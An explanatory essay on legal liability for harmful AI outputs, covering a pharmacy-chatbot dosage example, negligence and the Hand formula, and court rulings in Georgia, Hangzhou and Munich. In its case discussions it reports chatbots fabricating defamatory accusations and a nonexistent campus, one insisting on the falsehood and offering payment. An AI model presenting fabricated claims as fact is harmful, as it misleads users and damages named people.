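# Legal responsibility for AI outputs: does it depend on being able to explain and control the model?

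## What does it mean to hold a developer responsible for a model's output?

When something an AI system writes or does causes harm, whoever is legally responsible must answer for it in law, usually by paying compensation. The harm may be an injury after bad medical advice, a false accusation against a real person, or a loss that a software agent causes while acting for its user. Most of the rules that apply are far older than AI and come from contract and from tort, the branch of private law that deals with wrongs such as carelessness and defamation. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), expects the United States to deal with AI harms mainly through tort until legislators regulate AI development in advance. American courts have begun to hear the first large group of such tort suits.

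Developers cannot fully explain why a model gave a particular answer, or promise that it will never give a harmful one. Some people conclude that it would be unfair to hold a company responsible for what it can neither explain nor control, while others see the decision to sell such a product as all the more reason to do so.

### How a language model produces an answer

A model is a mathematical function that turns inputs into outputs. In a language model the input is text, which software first splits into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model computes a probability for every token that might come next. The software then usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. A two-hundred-word answer takes a few hundred rounds, and the random picks mean the same question can get different answers.

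The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine how strongly each unit in the network acts on the next. No engineer chooses these numbers. During pre-training, the developer feeds the network an enormous quantity of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the network's predictions of the next token. In post-training, people or automated checkers score the model's answers, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, including refusals of dangerous requests. The developer, or a company that licenses the model, then builds it into a product with standing instructions, filters that block some inputs and outputs, and perhaps a database for the model to consult.

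Nobody writes the rule behind a particular answer from a language model. In an ordinary dosage calculator, a programmer has written a line that multiplies body weight by milligrams per kilogram, and an expert witness could find and check it. A language model has no such line, because the calculation is spread across weights that the model also uses for unrelated tasks. An engineer who has kept the weights, the input and the random draws can in principle repeat the whole calculation and print every number in it, but a person reading the printout would learn almost nothing about why the model gave that answer. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which over a hundred experts helped to prepare, says that researchers often cannot trace how a given input leads to a specific output. Interpretability researchers study a network's internal computations to try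 to make this possible.

### Explaining, predicting, reducing, guaranteeing

Suppose a pharmacy chain puts a chatbot on its website, using a model licensed from a developer. A woman asks how many millilitres of a liquid medicine she should take, and gives her weight and the strength printed on the bottle. The medicine comes in two strengths, one twice as concentrated as the other. Her bottle is the stronger one, but the chatbot gives the correct volume for the weaker one. She follows the answer for several days and is hospitalised with liver damage.

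Did the developer "understand" or "control" its model? Arguments over that question tend to run together four different abilities:

- explaining, after the event, why the model produced this answer;
- predicting, before the event, what the model will do;
- lowering the rate at which it produces answers of a certain kind;
- guaranteeing that it never produces one.

The developer in the example probably cannot explain the answer. Perhaps most web pages about this medicine describe the weaker version, or perhaps the model happened to sample an unlikely token. Both explanations are plausible and consistent with the chat log, but that does not show that either is faithful, meaning that it reports the factors that actually produced the output.

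The developer could have estimated how often the model would give wrong dosage answers, even though nobody could have predicted that it would answer this woman's question wrongly. Suppose that before release the developer had asked the model 10,000 dosage questions and found 40 wrong answers, most of which confused one strength with another. It would then have known that roughly four in a thousand such answers would be wrong, and in what way. Similarly, a fire insurer can estimate how many houses will burn without knowing which ones. This matters in law because foreseeability concerns the kind of harm that a reasonable person would have anticipated, and a test like this one reveals the kind of harm without identifying the victim.

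Now suppose the developer trains the model further on examples with two strengths, connects it to a database of medicine leaflets and adds a filter that passes the riskiest questions to a pharmacist. The developer then repeats the test and counts 4 errors. The error rate has fallen tenfold, but the developer may understand the earlier errors no better than before.

More testing of this sort could not guarantee that the chatbot will never give a wrong dose. Even if all 10,000 answers had been correct, the true error rate could be as high as about 3 in 10,000 at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence (the rule of thumb is three divided by the number of independent trials). With a million dosage questions a year, that rate would mean about 300 wrong answers. Real customers also phrase things in ways that testers did not think of. The pharmacy could make sure that its chatbot never gives a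 wrong dose by taking it down or replacing it with a fixed table, but neither company can guarantee this while offering the open-ended chatbot.

Explanation is also possible without the other three. If the chatbot had copied its figure from an out-of-date leaflet in the database, an engineer might quickly find the leaflet in the log, replace it with the current one, see the answer change, and so have a good explanation of the error. This could happen even if nobody had predicted the error, and correcting one leaflet wouldn't guarantee that the chatbot answered the next question correctly.

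Real systems show much the same pattern as the invented one. Bengio and colleagues report that developers often cannot explain a model's behaviour, anticipate specific failures or demonstrate that failures will not occur. They also report that many kinds of failure, including fabricated facts, had become less common over the previous year, and that new training methods and access to outside tools reduce failures but usually do not eliminate them. They cite a study in which models gave potentially harmful answers to 19 per cent of medical questions. The models in that study date from before February 2026, so the figure is a poor guide to current systems' error rate, but it does show that dosage errors are a realistic example.

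### Who can be sued, and on what grounds

English law is a good place to start because the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers supported by the Ministry of Justice and chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, has examined how it applies to AI. The taskforce published its Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms on 7 July 2026 (Fountain Court, *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms*, 2026). The statement covers unintended harm. It does not bind any court, but Mills & Reeve expects judges to take notice of it (*FutureProof*, 2026).

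The injured woman could sue the developer, which trained the model, or the pharmacy, which deployed it. A user can also be a defendant. If a nurse asked the question and gave the dose to a patient, the patient might sue the nurse or the nurse's employer. Actual supply chains are longer, and Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* adds data providers, application developers and hosting suppliers. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that no one in the chain sees all of it, which makes it hard to establish where a fault arose.

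A model cannot be sued in English law because it has no legal personality, meaning that it cannot hold rights or owe duties. Responsibility therefore has to fall on people and companies. An employer is vicariously liable for wrongs that its employees commit at work, but a chatbot is not a person who can commit a wrong, so the pharmacy is not vicariously liable for the chatbot as it would be for a careless pharmacist. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, has raised the possibility of legal personality for some AI systems. According to Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality*, the Commission doubted that this would suit all AI systems and thought it would be hard to draw a line between those that should have it and those that should not.

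Where no contract settles the matter, the claimant will mainly rely on negligence. She has to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, that it breached the duty by doing less than a reasonable person in its position would have done, that the breach caused her damage, and that damage of this kind was foreseeable. The pharmacy's duty is probably easier to establish than the developer's. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* cites the Taskforce's example of a radiologist, who owes the patient a duty of care whether she reads the scan with or without AI. The developer of a specialised scan-reading tool may owe a duty if it knew, or should have known, that errors were likely, that radiologists would struggle to spot them and that they would cause harm. The developer of a general-purpose model probably owes none for uses that were unforeseeable or insufficiently tested.

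The dosage case falls between the two. The model is general, but people predictably ask chatbots about medicines, and a customer is less likely than a radiologist to notice a mistake. The argument over duty and breach would be about what the developer knew of such errors and what it did about them, and its test results would matter more than any explanation of this one answer. The missing explanation makes causation harder to prove. If the alleged breach is that the developer skipped the extra training, the woman has to show that the training would have prevented the answer she got.

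Contract differs because the parties set the standard themselves. The Taskforce expects companies in the chain to divide the risk usually by contract. HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability* reports that, according to the consultation draft, a supplier that warrants a certain level of accuracy is in breach if its system falls short, however careful the supplier was. The developer could promise the pharmacy that 99.9 per cent of dosage answers will be correct. To keep that promise, it must measure and reduce the error rate, but it need not explain any of the answers. The customer, who is not a party to that agreement, would ordinarily need another legal basis for a claim.

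Strict liability means liability without proof of carelessness, and product liability is its best-known form. The claimant must show that a product was less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that this defect injured her. In England the Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes this liability for death, personal injury and damage to private property. The Taskforce reads the Act as covering AI only inside physical products, which, as Mills & Reeve note, excludes most chatbots. A patient injured by a dispensing machine running the same model might therefore have a claim that the website's customer lacks. The Law Commission is reviewing the point.

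Hospitals face a stricter rule on a different legal basis, their duty to patients, which they cannot pass on to a supplier. According to the Taskforce, an NHS trust could be liable for a fault in a diagnostic tool it bought even if it had taken every reasonable precaution, and would then have to seek a contribution from the tool's developer.

Defamation protects reputation, so suppose the chatbot also says, falsely, that a named local pharmacist lost her licence for overdosing patients. She can sue whoever counts as the publisher. In its final statement, the Taskforce looks for a person who participated in or authorised the publication. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), this is more likely if someone checks the output by hand before it goes out, or if a business deliberately uses AI to publish statements to the public. A related claim, negligent misstatement, would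 treat the wrong dose as a careless statement. The Taskforce thinks a court is unlikely to regard the developer as having made that statement, and looks instead to the business that presents the chatbot as communicating with its authority.

### AI as "a technology that is autonomous"

The Taskforce defines AI as "a technology that is autonomous". In the draft, "autonomous" meant able to generate outputs that nobody had determined or programmed in advance. The Taskforce breaks autonomy down into an unpredictable relationship between input and output, opacity in the reasoning that connects them, and the user's limited ability to control the output. *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (SCL, 2026) reports that the Taskforce considers these traits legally significant, rather than any particular architecture. *AI & liability* (Mishcon de Reya, 2026) explains that the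 Taskforce singled out autonomy because English private law had previously had to deal with it only in human beings.

The Taskforce's definition fits the pharmacy's chatbot, but it describes the developer's position only loosely. Opacity means that the system's answers can't be explained. Unpredictability applies mostly to single answers, since the error rate over 10,000 answers is much more predictable. The user is the one with limited control. The woman at her screen could do little more than rephrase her question, while the developer could retrain the model, filter its answers or withdraw it. A system can therefore meet the full definition while its developer still has considerable influence over how often it does harm.

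An AI system's autonomy and unpredictability may excuse its developer, worsen the developer's position, or only make the case against it harder to prove, and the Taskforce's work gives some support to each view. The Taskforce considers a developer or deployer "highly likely" to be liable when an AI system causes harm by acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable, as quoted in Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). Unpredictability can therefore excuse a developer, but only if the kind of act was unforeseeable and not just the particular instance. Pinsent Masons, however, conclude from the statement that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for what it does without that input. The draft statement also accepted that a court might sometimes find that a professional who could not predict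 or check a system's outputs should not have used AI at all.

As for proof, the Law Gazette reports that the drafters concede "liability gaps" may emerge where claimants cannot prove what caused an autonomous system's decision. The Taskforce is confident that English courts can cope. Bengio and colleagues are less sure that existing liability rules suit general-purpose AI, because harms are hard to trace to particular design choices and responsibility is spread across many companies. Of the three answers, excuse would help developers most, and it rests on the old principle that nobody can owe a duty to do something they cannot do.

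## Can there be a duty to prevent harm that nobody can explain or predict?

Philosophers put the principle as "ought implies can". A bystander who cannot swim has no duty to swim out to a drowning child. Applied to AI developers, the principle yields an argument from inability:

1. A duty to do something requires the ability to do it.
2. Developers cannot explain their models' outputs or fully steer them.
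3. So developers have no duty to prevent harmful outputs.

If the argument is sound, the woman whom the pharmacy's chatbot misled has no negligence claim against the developer, because negligence requires a duty of care.

### Matthias's "responsibility gap"

Andreas Matthias (2004) gave the argument its best-known philosophical form in *The responsibility gap*. He holds that a person is responsible for an action only if she knows the facts surrounding it (the knowledge condition) and can choose freely among alternatives and so determine what happens (the control condition). With an ordinary machine, somebody usually meets both conditions. The operator knows from the instructions what the machine will do, and is responsible for the result of using it as intended. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, someone who burns down his house with a candle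 is solely responsible, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible.

Matthias thinks that nobody meets the conditions for responsibility when a machine keeps learning after it is sold. In one of his examples, a lift that adjusts its program to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer wrote a sound learning algorithm but could not have predicted or prevented the wait. In another, a robot dog learns to gallop to save battery and runs into a child. In his view, it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible for either harm. He calls this the responsibility gap, and means it to cover legal liability as well as moral blame. Society could avoid the gap by giving up such machines, but he considers that unrealistic. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, a handbook chapter, names him and Robert Sparrow as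 the main philosophers who believe that the gap exists.

Two of the replies already appear in Matthias's footnotes. In one, he allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising their dangers, but sets this aside as a separate matter. In court it is often the main issue, since a claimant can sue over the sale or the missing warning. In the other, he concedes that the manufacturer can predict performance statistically, for instance that 97 per cent of lifts will run within 1 per cent of their best, but dismisses this because it does not guarantee against errors. Claimants in negligence have never had to demand such a guarantee.

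His argument is also weaker for today's language models than for his lift, whose program kept changing after it was installed in the customer's building. A language model's weights usually stay fixed between updates, so a developer can test the same weights that customers will use, though not every prompt they will type.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) divide the responsibility gap into four: gaps in culpability, in moral accountability, in accountability to the public, and in people's active responsibility for preventing harm. They reject both the view that the gap is an illusion and the hope that one new law or technical tool could close it. They propose designing machines, and the organisations around them, for "meaningful human control". The division matters for compensation because a court could order the lift company to pay the executive's losses even if nobody deserved blame or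 could tell him why the lift had left him there.

### What a developer is able to do

A developer's duty to prevent harm can attach to earlier decisions that it controlled, even if it could not have stopped the harm as it happened. A lifeguard who cannot swim is unable to reach a drowning child, but he should not have taken the job. Similarly, the developer in the pharmacy example could not have caught the wrong answer while the model was producing it. Months earlier, however, it could have tested the model on dosage questions, trained it on examples involving bottles of two strengths, or forbidden the pharmacy to use it for dosing.

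Developers can steer their models a good deal, though not fully. Ramakrishnan concludes that developers now have substantial control over how freely a model answers questions about safe doses of a common medicine. They can train it on examples of good answers, and they can write down principles of behaviour and use these to generate training data. A duty of care requires only reasonable care, so partial control is enough for a court to ask whether the developer used it reasonably. Because their control is incomplete, developers have no duty to prevent every harmful output, but a negligence claim doesn't depend on such a duty.

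Courts also judge care by an objective standard, not by the defendant's own best efforts. In Nettleship v Weston (1971), the English Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the standard of a competent one. A start-up with no safety staff therefore cannot defend itself by showing that it did all it could. Following industry practice is not always enough either. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, cites American decisions in which common practice fell short of reasonable care.

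Under this objective standard, a court cannot fault a developer for failing to filter out an error that no developer could have filtered out. It would have to find fault with something else the developer did, such as releasing the model.

Abungu argues that developers caused their own inability to explain or predict harm. They chose large neural networks over more transparent methods because the networks performed better, and they chose to let agents act without fixed instructions for every case. Abungu calls these "abstraction choices", because an engineer abstracts by specifying a component's inputs and outputs and leaving the rest aside. On this view, it would be unfair to let a company escape liability by pointing to unpredictability that it had engineered. But the transparent methods Abungu lists, such as decision trees and rule-based systems, could not hold an open-ended conversation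 about a customer's medicines, so the developer's real choice was whether to offer such a chatbot, and for which uses. Abungu gives a good reason for refusing to treat opacity as an excuse, but a claimant would still have to show that choosing an opaque model for this job was careless.

### Foreseeable at what level of detail?

Even a developer that could have acted is not liable in negligence for harm that a reasonable person would not have foreseen. With AI systems, a great deal depends on how one describes the harm. Abungu imagines a hospital that lets an AI agent schedule its operations. The agent places a heart patient too low on the list, and the patient dies. Lawyers could describe this in at least three ways:

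- an AI agent's mistake killed a patient;
- a scheduling agent ranked an urgent case below less urgent ones;
- this agent's planning method interacted with this hospital's data in a way that moved this patient down the list.

Almost anyone could have foreseen the event in its broadest description, and a developer that tested the agent might well have foreseen that it would misrank urgent cases, but nobody could have foreseen the exact interaction. The claimant will argue for a broad description and the developer for a narrow one, and the court's choice can decide the case.

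American courts consider foreseeability at three points. The judge considers it when deciding whether the defendant owed a duty. The jury considers it when deciding whether the defendant breached that duty, and again when deciding proximate cause, which means whether the harm was too remote from the breach for the defendant to be liable. When deciding breach, juries consider the foreseeable dangers in fairly broad terms. Abungu borrows the example of two friends who drive home equally drunk. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers, but they were equally negligent because they exposed other people to the same range of dangers. For proximate cause, juries look more closely at the particular injury, which must be of the same general kind as the foreseeable risk.

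Abungu sees duty as the main obstacle. Courts in Arizona and Wisconsin no longer consider foreseeability when deciding whether a duty existed, and those in a handful of other states consider only broad categories of risk. Most state courts examine the particular injury or risk, so the hospital agent's developer might get the claim dismissed before a jury heard it. Abungu wants judges in those states, when deciding duty, to treat any personal injury as foreseeable if an autonomous agent causes it through misuse, malfunction or misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what people intended). Juries would still examine the particular facts when deciding breach and proximate cause.

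Describing harm too broadly makes everything foreseeable. "AI can hurt people" is true of the whole industry, and a developer could not tell from it what to change. The tort scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating object that a duty to guard against unforeseeable harm is unlikely to produce any extra precaution. Abungu replies that the later stages still protect careful developers, and that easier access to a remedy is valuable in itself. A description may be specific enough if somebody could have acted on it. "The model confuses the two strengths of this medicine" meets that test, because a developer who knew it could add a filter or a notice, even without knowing why the model confuses them.

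It also matters who has to foresee the harm. In *The Foreseeability Paradox*, Rane argues that ordinary users cannot. People anticipate one another's mistakes by drawing on shared biology and experience, and they wrongly do the same with software that writes like a person. AI errors are often unlike human ones. Rane's examples include an image classifier that identified wolves by the snow behind them, and an Anthropic model that ran a vending machine and stocked it with tungsten cubes. A user would be unlikely to guess such failures, whereas a developer knows that its models behave oddly and can look for problems. Rane's paradox is that the companies best able to foresee harm currently have the least incentive to try.

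Rane would therefore put the burden of foresight on the companies. Courts would presume that an AI system is less predictable than a person. A developer could rebut the presumption by publishing thorough analyses of its model's behaviour or having independent testers try the model on a realistic range of uses. Some defendants have argued the opposite. After a fatal crash involving Autopilot, Tesla said that the driver should have been paying attention and stepped in, but the jury was not persuaded.

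### Medicines, animals and employees

Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s without a complete account of how they cause unconsciousness. A drug company owes a duty of care whether or not it knows how its product works. In Lance v. Wyeth (2014), which Ramakrishnan cites, Pennsylvania's highest court said this duty may require a company to give a warning, strengthen a warning, or take the drug off the market. The court held that a company breaches the duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Evidence of such harm comes largely from trials and reports of side effects. A drug trial covers one substance, at set doses, in patients with a particular condition, but a general-purpose model has no such limits on its use, so a good test result is weaker evidence of how it will behave.

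The owner of a tiger must pay if it bites someone, even if he took every reasonable precaution and even though he cannot explain or fully control the animal. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts should treat the development of frontier AI the same way. But the tiger rule is one of strict liability, so it does not help a claimant who has to prove that a developer breached a duty of care. Tigers are also rare pets that benefit hardly anyone except their owners. Ramakrishnan points out that the Third Restatement, an influential summary of American tort law, excludes activities in common use from strict liability for abnormal danger, and that dangerous AI capabilities are likely to spread. However, the comparison also understates developers' responsibility, because they shape a model's behaviour far more than an owner shapes a tiger's.

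Employers cannot see into their employees' minds either. Ramakrishnan notes that when someone sues an employer for careless hiring or supervision, courts look at evidence such as accident rates and the quality of training, and do not require anyone to explain the employee's brain. Courts could assess a developer on similar evidence. But a model does not risk losing its job or being sued, as a careless employee does. A flaw in one model can also affect every pharmacy that uses it on the same day, whereas a careless pharmacist endangers only the customers at one counter.

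### When no precaution is known

Negligence law has the most difficulty with failures that no known technique would have prevented, and Weil expects claimants to lose such cases. If he runs someone over in his SUV, he writes, the court will ask whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the risk to others. Similarly, he thinks a court would examine whether a developer had done the standard training and testing, but not its decision to build and release a system that it poorly understood.

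In a July 2026 manuscript quoted by Ramakrishnan, Weil argues that negligence "has no purchase" on failures that current science cannot predict or prevent, because a court cannot name a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take. He wants strict liability to apply, as it does to blasting with dynamite. That would fit the traditional rationale described in *Just Strict Liability*, that strict liability is a backup for activities that are extraordinarily dangerous but reasonable, and so not negligent.

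Ramakrishnan replies that the missing precaution may be to keep the model off the market. Economists who study tort law distinguish how carefully people do something from how much of it they do, and many hold that negligence law can regulate only the care. A driver who takes a longer route for the scenery exposes more pedestrians to danger, but few judges would let a jury find him negligent for that. Ramakrishnan thinks this distinction does not protect developers. One can describe releasing a model with a large remaining risk as releasing too much or as releasing carelessly, and he finds the second description more natural.

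Ramakrishnan adds that courts do sometimes find fault with an activity itself. Besides Lance v. Wyeth, he cites Bolton v Stone (1951), in which a cricket ball hit a woman in the road outside a ground. Lord Reid said that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all. The woman lost because the risk was very small. Judges do not fault people for taking the scenic drive because society accepts it, but Ramakrishnan sees no such acceptance of releasing AI systems that may do serious harm in ways nobody can prevent. He thinks a developer who told a jury that it had been unable to reduce the risk would risk punitive damages.

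Ramakrishnan also looked for cases in which a developer argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent, and found none. In the suit over the suicide of the teenager Adam Raine, for example, OpenAI answered that it had tested its model thoroughly and taken reasonable precautions. This suggests that the companies' lawyers expect a defence of reasonable care to work better than one of impossibility. It is weak evidence of how courts would treat an impossibility defence, since few of these cases have reached judgment.

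Some legal authority supports Weil's reading. Ramakrishnan acknowledges that the Third Restatement leaves room for judges to find no duty where the plaintiff complains only that the defendant made a product at all. In Walters v. OpenAI (2025), a Georgia judge refused to treat releasing an error-prone chatbot as negligent in itself.

The two scholars nevertheless agree that the responsible course for a developer may sometimes be to hold a model back until safeguards improve. Weil doubts that a court applying negligence law would ever reach that conclusion.

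### Working through the Hand formula

Judge Learned Hand's formula in United States v. Carroll Towing (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose from its moorings, makes the disagreement more precise. Let B be the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Omitting the precaution is negligent if B is less than P × L. If the precaution would only reduce the risk, B is compared with the expected loss it would avoid. Juries rarely do this calculation, but Abungu cites the case for the factors they weigh, which are the likelihood and severity of the harm and what the defendant could have done about it.

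Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot answers a million dosage questions a year and gets 4,000 of them wrong. One wrong answer in 200 injures someone, and the average injury costs £50,000. That makes 20 injuries a year and an expected loss of £1 million. A better filter would cost £200,000 a year, including the pharmacists' time and the annoyance of customers whose harmless questions it delays. It would prevent 18 of the 20 injuries, reducing the expected loss by £900,000. Leaving out the filter is therefore negligent, and we can work this out without knowing why the model confuses the two bottles.

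Suppose the filter still leaves two injuries a year that nobody knows how to prevent. The developer could still delay the dosage feature for a year, which would avoid an expected loss of £100,000 but cost, say, £400,000 in lost profit. Releasing the feature is reasonable on these figures, even if Ramakrishnan is right that release can be a breach. The two injured customers would need strict liability or some other basis for a claim.

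Now suppose that no filter works and only delay can prevent any of the 20 injuries. Delay would still cost £400,000 and would avoid a loss of £1 million. If the court accepts delay as a precaution, the release was negligent. Weil expects the court to consider only ways of making a released model safer. In that case it has no B to put into the formula and the claim fails, even though the expected loss is ten times larger than in the case where the filter worked.

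The answer may change again if the court counts benefits to other people. If the chatbot also saves 30 customers a year from injuries caused by misreading the leaflet, delay would cost another £1.5 million, or £1.9 million in all, and the release would be reasonable. Ramakrishnan gives such benefits a lot of weight because developers cannot charge for all the good their models do. He prefers negligence to strict liability partly because courts applying negligence can take those benefits into account.

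These calculations all require known probabilities, which we lack for the failures that worry Weil most. In a footnote about developers who can't afford to pay for the harm they cause, Ramakrishnan imagines a $200 billion catastrophe whose probability would fall from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent if the developer spent an extra $190 million on safety. That would avoid an expected loss of $1.8 billion, so it would be negligent not to spend the money. If the true probabilities were a hundred times smaller, the spending would avoid an expected loss of only $18 million, and a reasonable developer could decline. Without a test that can distinguish a 1 per cent risk from a 0.01 per cent one, a jury would have to choose between the experts' guesses, even if it had no doubt that delay counts as a precaution.

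## What have courts decided when a developer could not rule out false outputs?

Courts in Georgia, Hangzhou and Munich have ruled on cases in which a company's AI system generated a false statement. Each system was of a kind known to "hallucinate", meaning to present fabricated information as fact, and none of the companies could prevent every such error. Errors of this general kind were plainly foreseeable, so the parties argued about other issues. The companies won in Georgia and Hangzhou, where the claimants wanted money, but Google lost in Munich, where the claimants wanted it to stop repeating the statements.

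### Georgia: Walters v. OpenAI

Mark Walters hosts nationally syndicated American radio programmes about gun rights. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, an organisation to which both men had ties. After several failed attempts, he got a summary containing an invented accusation that Walters had embezzled the foundation's money. Riehl doubted it from the start and knew within 90 minutes that it was false. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and on 19 May 2025 Judge Cason of the Georgia Superior Court ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

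Walters argued that it was negligent to release ChatGPT knowing that it would make things up. Law professor Eric Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes the judge, who knew of no case holding a publisher negligent "merely because it knows it can make a mistake". She reasoned that such a rule would make a developer liable for every mistaken output, however careful it had been, which would amount to strict liability. Georgia requires a publisher to show the skill and care normal in its profession, but Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done. He also did not contradict OpenAI's expert, who testified that the company led the industry in reducing such errors. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v OpenAI LLC* (2025), OpenAI's extensive warnings about hallucinations also counted in its favour.

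This part of the ruling owes much to how Walters argued his case. The only precaution he proposed was not to release the product. Another claimant might propose a filter that withholds any accusation of crime against a named person unless a retrieved document supports it. A judge could then compare OpenAI's practice with a specific alternative and ask how burdensome it would have been. Goldman worries that OpenAI is so large that it more or less sets the industry standard itself. It will probably always meet that standard, while smaller developers may not.

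Walters would have lost even if he had proved negligence. The judge held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the summary as fact. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT invented things, had seen the warnings, and knew that the model's data ended before the lawsuit began. As a public figure, Walters also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. He conceded he had suffered no actual damage, and he could not get punitive damages because he had never asked for a retraction.

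Inforrm, a media law blog, counts three independent grounds for the decision: no defamatory meaning, no fault and no recoverable damages. Any one of them would have been enough, so the passage on negligence is weaker authority than if the outcome had depended on it. It is also weaker because a single trial judge decided the case. The ABA Journal reported that Walters's lawyer said afterwards they were considering their options, but Inforrm's review of the case a year later mentions no appeal.

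### Hangzhou: a campus that did not exist

In June 2025 a man asked a Chinese chatbot about applying to a university. The chatbot described a campus that the university did not have, and repeated that it existed when he objected. It also generated an offer to pay him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if the information was wrong, and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan. The developer replied that the offer was not its own, that it had taken due care, and that the man had lost nothing.

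The court dismissed the claim, and neither side appealed. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, dates the judgment to December 2025, while Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG dates it to January 2026. January cannot be right, because the court announced on 29 December 2025 that the judgment had already taken legal effect.

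The chatbot's offer did not bind the developer. In Chinese law only people and organisations can make a binding declaration, and the developer had not used the chatbot to communicate any decision to pay. The court also thought the man could not reasonably have relied on the offer, because generated text is so uncertain.

The court still had to decide whether the developer was liable for the false information itself. If the chatbot had been a product, the developer might have been strictly liable for a defect. The court classified it as a service, so the man had to prove fault. It reasoned that the chatbot's output has no standardised, stable quality that anyone could inspect, and that strict liability would overburden developers and hold back innovation.

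According to CTILS, the court divided the developer's duty of care into three parts. Developers must screen strictly for illegal and harmful content. They must tell users plainly that answers may be wrong, which this developer had done on its welcome page, in the user agreement and in the interface. They must also take the technical measures that are standard in the industry, so that the service is about as reliable as others on the market. The developer had completed the security assessments the state requires and showed that it had several layers of safeguards. This was enough for an ordinary chatbot, but the court would expect more of services in healthcare, psychological counselling or emotional companionship, so the pharmacy's chatbot would face a stricter test.

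Chinese regulations require providers to take effective measures to improve accuracy, but not to guarantee it. The court considered the developer technically unable to check every answer to every possible question. This is a limited use of "ought implies can", since the developer's other duties still applied.

Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* reports that the court also referred to developers' limited control over what their models generate. The claimant, much like Walters, also could not show harm, because the false information had not affected any of his later decisions. The King & Wood Mallesons lawyers think it is unclear what a provider should have done if a hallucination leads to mental harm or death.

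### Munich: Google's AI Overviews

Verlagshaus24 is the online shop of a Munich publisher. When someone typed its name into Google, autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". On 20 January 2026, that search produced an AI Overview, a generated summary that Google displays with its search results. The summary opened by confirming that the publisher was known for dubious business practices, and linked it to companies associated with subscription traps. The source it cited, a law firm's warning about another business, did not mention the publisher.

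The publisher and a subsidiary emailed Google a lawyer's letter on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they then used. On 10 February the same search still produced a similar text. On 28 May 2026, Munich Regional Court I (2026) ordered Google not to repeat most of the statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

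Google's main defence was that it had only displayed other people's information. Because ordinary search engines do only that, Germany's Federal Court of Justice requires them to act only when someone notifies them of an obvious violation. The Munich judges, however, held that the overviews were Google's own statements. The AI had summarised the results in its own words, under its own headings, with advice to the reader. Most importantly, the overviews contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google had introduced the AI and offered it to the public, and only Google could influence its algorithms.

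The judges referred to Google's "influence" but did not find that it could determine what each overview would contain. They found that Google could compare an overview with its source pages, automatically if necessary, and had failed to do so even after the complaints. This comparison requires only the overview and its sources.

The judges also considered who else the publisher could have sued. The owners of the linked pages had not made the false statements, so if Google had to act only on obvious violations, a victim whose case needed closer examination might have no remedy against anyone. The judges did not think AI Overviews needed the special protection of search engines, since people can use the internet without these overviews. They gave Google's freedom of expression little weight, partly because the text came from an algorithm and did not express anyone's conviction.

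At the hearing, Google argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The judges replied that a speaker remains liable for a false statement even if the audience could have disproved it. They added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link each time.

By then the overview had changed, and a newer version told readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious business. Google argued that there was therefore no risk of repetition. The court disagreed because Google had not signed an undertaking to pay a penalty if the statements reappeared, and because, even by Google's own account, nobody could be certain that the algorithms would not generate them again. Google's inability to guarantee its output helped the publisher but was not decisive on its own. An undertaking would not have made the model more predictable, yet the court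 accepted that a suitable one would have removed the risk of repetition in law.

The court refused to ban two of the claims that the publisher challenged. One, that the publisher worked with a debt collection agency, was not damaging enough to put the burden of proof on Google, and the other appeared in neither overview. The judgment is an interim one from a court of first instance. Google said it would appeal, according to *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026), and the ruling was not yet final in June 2026.

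Other German courts have taken a similar line on different legal grounds. Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, describes three of their decisions:

- In September 2025 the Frankfurt Regional Court accepted that a false AI Overview could in principle make Google liable under competition law. It dismissed the case because the overview turned out not to be false, as PPC Land reports.
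- The Hamburg Regional Court, also in September 2025, applied the law of personality rights to a fabrication by a chatbot, so the approach extends beyond search engines.
- The Hamm Higher Regional Court relied on unfair competition law in May 2026 and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

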